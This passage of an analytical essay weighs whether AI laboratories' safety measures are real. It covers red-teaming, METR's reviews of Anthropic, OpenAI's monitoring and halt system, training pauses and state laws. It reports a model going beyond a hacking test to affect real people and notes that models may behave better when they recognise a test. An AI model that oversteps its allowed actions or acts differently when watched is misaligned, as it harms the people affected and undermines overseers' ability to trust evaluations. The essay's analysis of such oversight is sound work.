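A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users whatever the reason. Random scores would have a correlation near zero, so a low correlation alone doesn't make a benchmark useful.

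The paper describes the models and benchmarks of 2024, and the laboratories have since changed how they argue for safety. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues from a list of claims, starting with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Under both approaches, the more capable a model is, the harder it is for the laboratory to argue that it is safe, which is the reverse of safetywashing. The main weakness now is that the laboratories' claims may be untrue.

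### Attacking a model to find its faults

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before someone else does. The practice began in military war games and spread to computer security. Few people in AI knew of it when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025).

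In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed recent red-teaming exercises and the research literature. Governments and companies were citing red-teaming as a key safeguard, but it was unclear exactly what the term meant or what role it could play in regulation. They accepted that companies may use it effectively in private, but said that presenting it as a cure for every possible risk verged on security theater. They offered a list of questions for anyone planning an exercise to answer.

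If a red team tries 300 attacks and none succeeds, the true success rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 1%. At a 1% success rate, a million attempts would still produce 10,000 successes. The test also doesn't measure the success rate of attacks the team didn't think of. If a company reports only that it red-teamed a model, without the number of attempts or successes, the public learns about as much as it would from a sign saying that cameras are in use.

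Red-teaming practice has moved on since then. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's work on more than 100 products, says red teaming should imitate real attacks on whole products and not just test the models inside them. It also concedes that some scepticism about current efforts is healthy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that most exercises still focus on technical flaws in models, although the method is supposed to question whether a proposed solution suits the problem at all.

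The best evidence that such tests can be more than theater comes from one that went badly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 in 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of them the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the failure in August, and Anthropic published its own investigation in October.

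Nine in 43 is 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%. This isn't an estimate of how often customers would see such behaviour, because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and Anthropic had switched off safeguards that it applies to its generally released models. But the result could count against the model, unlike DubBot's record of no incidents in a quiet garage.

Safety tests protect people only if someone acts on the results. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. The people who respond to an alarming result therefore also have a product to sell. They may still act on it, but outsiders have good reason to want to see the results.

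### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has gone further than most outsiders in checking a laboratory's safety claims. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" in its August report, up from "very low" in the previous one. METR gave its assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

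METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training would prevent one. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. It also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

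If an AI laboratory has had no serious incidents, the reason matters. If a parking lot has no thefts because no thieves live nearby, the owner can't credit the robot and should worry when the neighbourhood changes. AI models are improving quickly, so reassurance based on what they can't yet do won't last.

METR's doubt about the methods also limits how much anyone should learn from a favourable report. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is really high. Suppose also that the company's methods would yield a "low" rating 95% of the time if the risk is low, and 60% of the time if it is high. A "low" rating then reduces the chance of high risk only from 10% to about 6.6%:

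$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.95} \approx 0.066.$$

If the methods would miss a high risk only 10% of the time, the same rating would reduce the chance of a high risk to about 1.2%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a laboratory should test its methods, for instance by checking whether they find problems that staff have planted in a model. Anthropic's report draws on experience with deliberately flawed training.

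Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing. The veto is still a problem because the public never hears about reviews that a company suppresses, so the published ones may be more favorable.

METR later got better terms. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. METR used that access to examine the danger that AI could speed up AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold in July.

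The public can't fully check that work either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help rival developers. But METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

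Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the companies socially, and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and it works in a building that hosts some of those employees. Similar ties might require an accountant to decline an audit.

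Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. It could publish a terrible finding but couldn't stop a training run. The charge that METR isn't independent is harder to reconcile with its conclusions. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 edition, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR's negative findings are public, unlike those allegedly removed from the report on Evolv's scanner.

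### What happens in OpenAI's 35 seconds

OpenAI's best-known monitoring figure is a response time of 35 seconds. The company's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models running on its research computers and can halt a job's output within that time after a decision to intervene. *Managing frontier AI risk*, an OpenAI account from 18 November 2026, places this system among several layers of protection.

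The 35 seconds cover the dispatch, arrival and action steps of the response chain, but not detection or verification. Suppose a monitoring program flags a model five minutes after it starts doing something harmful, and an investigator needs ten minutes to confirm the problem. The model then stops 15 minutes and 35 seconds after the harmful activity began. Cutting the 35 seconds to five would shorten the total by only 3%, so the speed of the halt is a poor measure of the speed of the whole response.

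The halt is still a strength. OpenAI owns the computers its research models run on and can cut off their output, while a guard has to cross a parking lot to reach a thief, who may run. The system also stops output if Control Room breaks down. People would notice such a fault quickly because it would interrupt their work, whereas a dummy camera or a dead alarm leaves a site unprotected without anyone noticing.

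Verification has a similar safeguard. According to CPO Magazine, the process must shut down if an investigator can't identify an alert as a false alarm within the time allowed. In Newark's camera system, by contrast, operators who doubted that a patrol car would come in time often did nothing.

When flagged tasks are stopped by default, false alarms halt harmless work, and there may be many of them. Suppose models carry out a million tasks a day, of which ten are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful tasks and wrongly flags one harmless task in 1,000 would produce nine correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Checking these alerts at five minutes each would take 84 hours a day, which would require about 11 full-time investigators on duty every day. With fewer investigators, a lot of harmless research would remain halted, and frustrated researchers would press for a higher alert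 threshold, which would let more harmful tasks through.

OpenAI can avoid this problem for one important kind of alert. It now trains its most capable models without live internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports. These models have no legitimate reason to be online, so nobody has to judge intent.

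Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power OpenAI needs during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI could have spent less if it wanted only to look careful, but the expense doesn't show that the monitoring works. Unannounced staged incidents would test that, if OpenAI published how many the monitors caught and how long each incident ran before it was halted.

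### Six weeks' delay, or two to three days

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pretraining is the long first stage of training, when a model learns from a vast amount of data.

Amodei had argued in September that the industry should slow down so that risk prevention could keep up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation of the delay. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed better alignment and security, and it wanted at least six weeks, mainly to improve both. The security work included protecting the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called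 six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

He also announced that Anthropic has paused general releases of new advanced models to let safety and security catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next ones.

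The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's 42-day training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect would still be a small fraction of 42 days, mainly because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. If researchers spend the six weeks finding better training methods, the January run will start later but can use those methods.

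Lifland thinks the 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic keeps it while AI takes over more of AI research. The group estimates that the wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legal waiting period for the whole industry, initially 60 to 90 days. The group expects this to delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

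The estimate of two to three days counts only lost time and omits what Anthropic does with the delay, which was the stated reason for it. Suppose the chance of someone stealing the weights is 1% a month with the old security and 0.5% with the new. Over a year, the new security would cut the risk of theft from 11.4% to 5.8%, even if the delay didn't postpone dangerous capabilities at all.

The delay doesn't necessarily deserve all the credit. If Anthropic had started training in November and finished the same security work in January, only the first six weeks would have had the weaker protection, and the risk over the year would have been about 6.5%. The delay itself would then account for less than one percentage point of the reduction. It would account for much more if the security work wouldn't have happened without it, or if flaws in a model's alignment are hard to fix once training has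 begun.

The estimate also can't measure the effect on other companies. Amodei hopes good practice will spread because rivals have to compete for staff who care about safety. He says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. Lifland is more pessimistic about this approach. He thinks making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, and therefore an agreement with China, whereas Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable.

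Investors didn't seem alarmed by the cost. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. The rise might mean that the delay cost little, or that it reassured investors worried about an accident or new regulation. One morning's share price isn't enough evidence to choose between these explanations.

OpenAI's own pause had a more concrete trigger. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Training restarted without a live connection, so outsiders can at least name something that changed. Anthropic could do the equivalent by stating in January what standard it had set and letting METR confirm that the company had met it. If training resumes after six weeks without this, nobody outside the company will know whether the pause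 achieved anything.

### Publishing a plan and auditing it

Voluntary measures are easy to drop, and American states have begun to require some of them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier-model developers with more than \$500 million in annual revenue. They must also publish frameworks, but have only 72 hours to report an incident. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at \$1 million.

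Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

A duty to publish lets outsiders compare what a company does with what it promised. OpenAI, for example, has published a governance framework explaining how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code of practice. But companies write their own promises, and vague ones are easier to keep. Outsiders also usually can't tell from a published plan whether staff follow it. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is less than the roughly \$1.4 million that the smallest company covered by its law takes in each day.

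An auditor can check whether a company keeps its safety promises. Suppose a company promises to review every serious alert within an hour. Under California and New York law, the public could read this promise, while an auditor could examine the records and report that staff met the deadline for 60% of those alerts. The audit would still be of little use if the promise was poorly chosen, as the score in New York's ShotSpotter contract was.

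Much therefore depends on who may audit. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. OpenAI has backed a California bill on standards for AI auditors and another on independent safety assessments. Neither company can settle the question alone, because a developer that chooses and pays its auditor can quietly favor a lenient one. The first Illinois audits are also more than a year away, while METR's view of a July model could be out of date by Christmas.

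### How far public commitments bind

There is a good case that the laboratories' public commitments are more than public relations. They bring computing costs and delays, and publishing them gives critics something to hold a company to. OpenAI's framework commits it to "halt further development" if a model reaches the "Critical" level of risk before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts thought OpenAI might already have passed its own red lines, an accusation they could make only because OpenAI had published them. In August, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, according to Axios, though outsiders can't know how much the criticism influenced that decision.

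Anthropic's risk report also discloses a good deal that a document meant only to calm people would have left out. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* devotes sections to its disclosures that the company had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and that unmonitored agents had once had access to sensitive resources.

However, the size of a sacrifice alone is a poor guide to sincerity. A six-week delay hurts a careless company about as much as a careful one, so a careless company could also accept it as advertising. Opening the records to an evaluator who can publish bad news hurts a company far more if there is bad news to find. The contract that pays a gun-detection vendor only if its software passes a test works the same way. METR's access is therefore a better sign of good faith than the delay, so long as Anthropic doesn't withdraw it after a bad review.

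Companies can also back out of these promises. OpenAI's framework is voluntary, though Fortune notes that EU law requires frontier developers to have some such policy. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is understandable, since holding back alone might just give the market to a less careful company, but it weakens the promise when competition is most intense. As with the warnings in the bluffing games, a promise to halt doesn't deter people who expect the company to break it.

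Shared rules would reduce that temptation. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, argues for limits on how far AI can outstrip people and for requiring developers to show that their safeguards are adequate at each successive threshold. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal does not specify where the first threshold lies or how a developer would pass.

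### When the model recognises the test

The comparison with parking lots is weakest on testing. Unlike a camera, which can't tell a burglar from an actor in a staged break-in, an AI model may be able to tell a test from real use, and may behave better when it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic's report lists this among its limitations, under the heading that such awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

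Suppose a model misbehaves in a share $m$ of real situations, recognises a share $r$ of tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. Testers will then see misbehaviour at a rate of

$$o = m\,(1-r).$$

Suppose a model misbehaves in one test in 1,000, but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises half of all tests, its real rate of misbehaviour is one in 500. If it recognises 90%, the real rate is one in 100. Running more tests would measure the observed rate, $o$, more precisely but wouldn't show what share of tests the model recognises, $r$.

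The same uncertainty affects apparent progress. If misbehaviour in tests falls from 2% to 0.5%, the new model may misbehave a quarter as often. Or it may be no better, but recognise 75% of tests and behave well in those, when the old model recognised none. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agreed that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 but disagreed about whether better training or awareness of the test explained the improvement.

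A visible guard does his job if thieves behave well while he is there, even if they do so only because he is watching. For a model, good behaviour that depends on being watched is a warning sign, because a laboratory wants to know what the model would do if the monitoring failed. But a company can monitor a far larger share of its models' actions than any garage can of its visitors' actions. If a model behaves well because it expects to be monitored everywhere, and it is, the monitoring provides useful protection, even though the model's behaviour isn't evidence of good aims.

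Laboratories have other advantages over a garage owner. They can run the same model through the same situation thousands of times, examine what happens inside it, and retrain it if they dislike the result. They can also change one safeguard at a time and measure the effect, which no owner can do with thieves. Unlike a patrol robot, which has to be noticed to deter anyone, their safeguards can work without being visible. A halt system would stop a model just as quickly even if nobody outside the laboratory had heard of it.

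The stakes for a laboratory trying to prevent a catastrophe are closer to those at the nuclear site than at the parking lot. Crime records also cover much the same population of thieves over many years, while a laboratory's evidence covers models that it will soon replace with more capable ones, which may fail in ways their predecessors couldn't.
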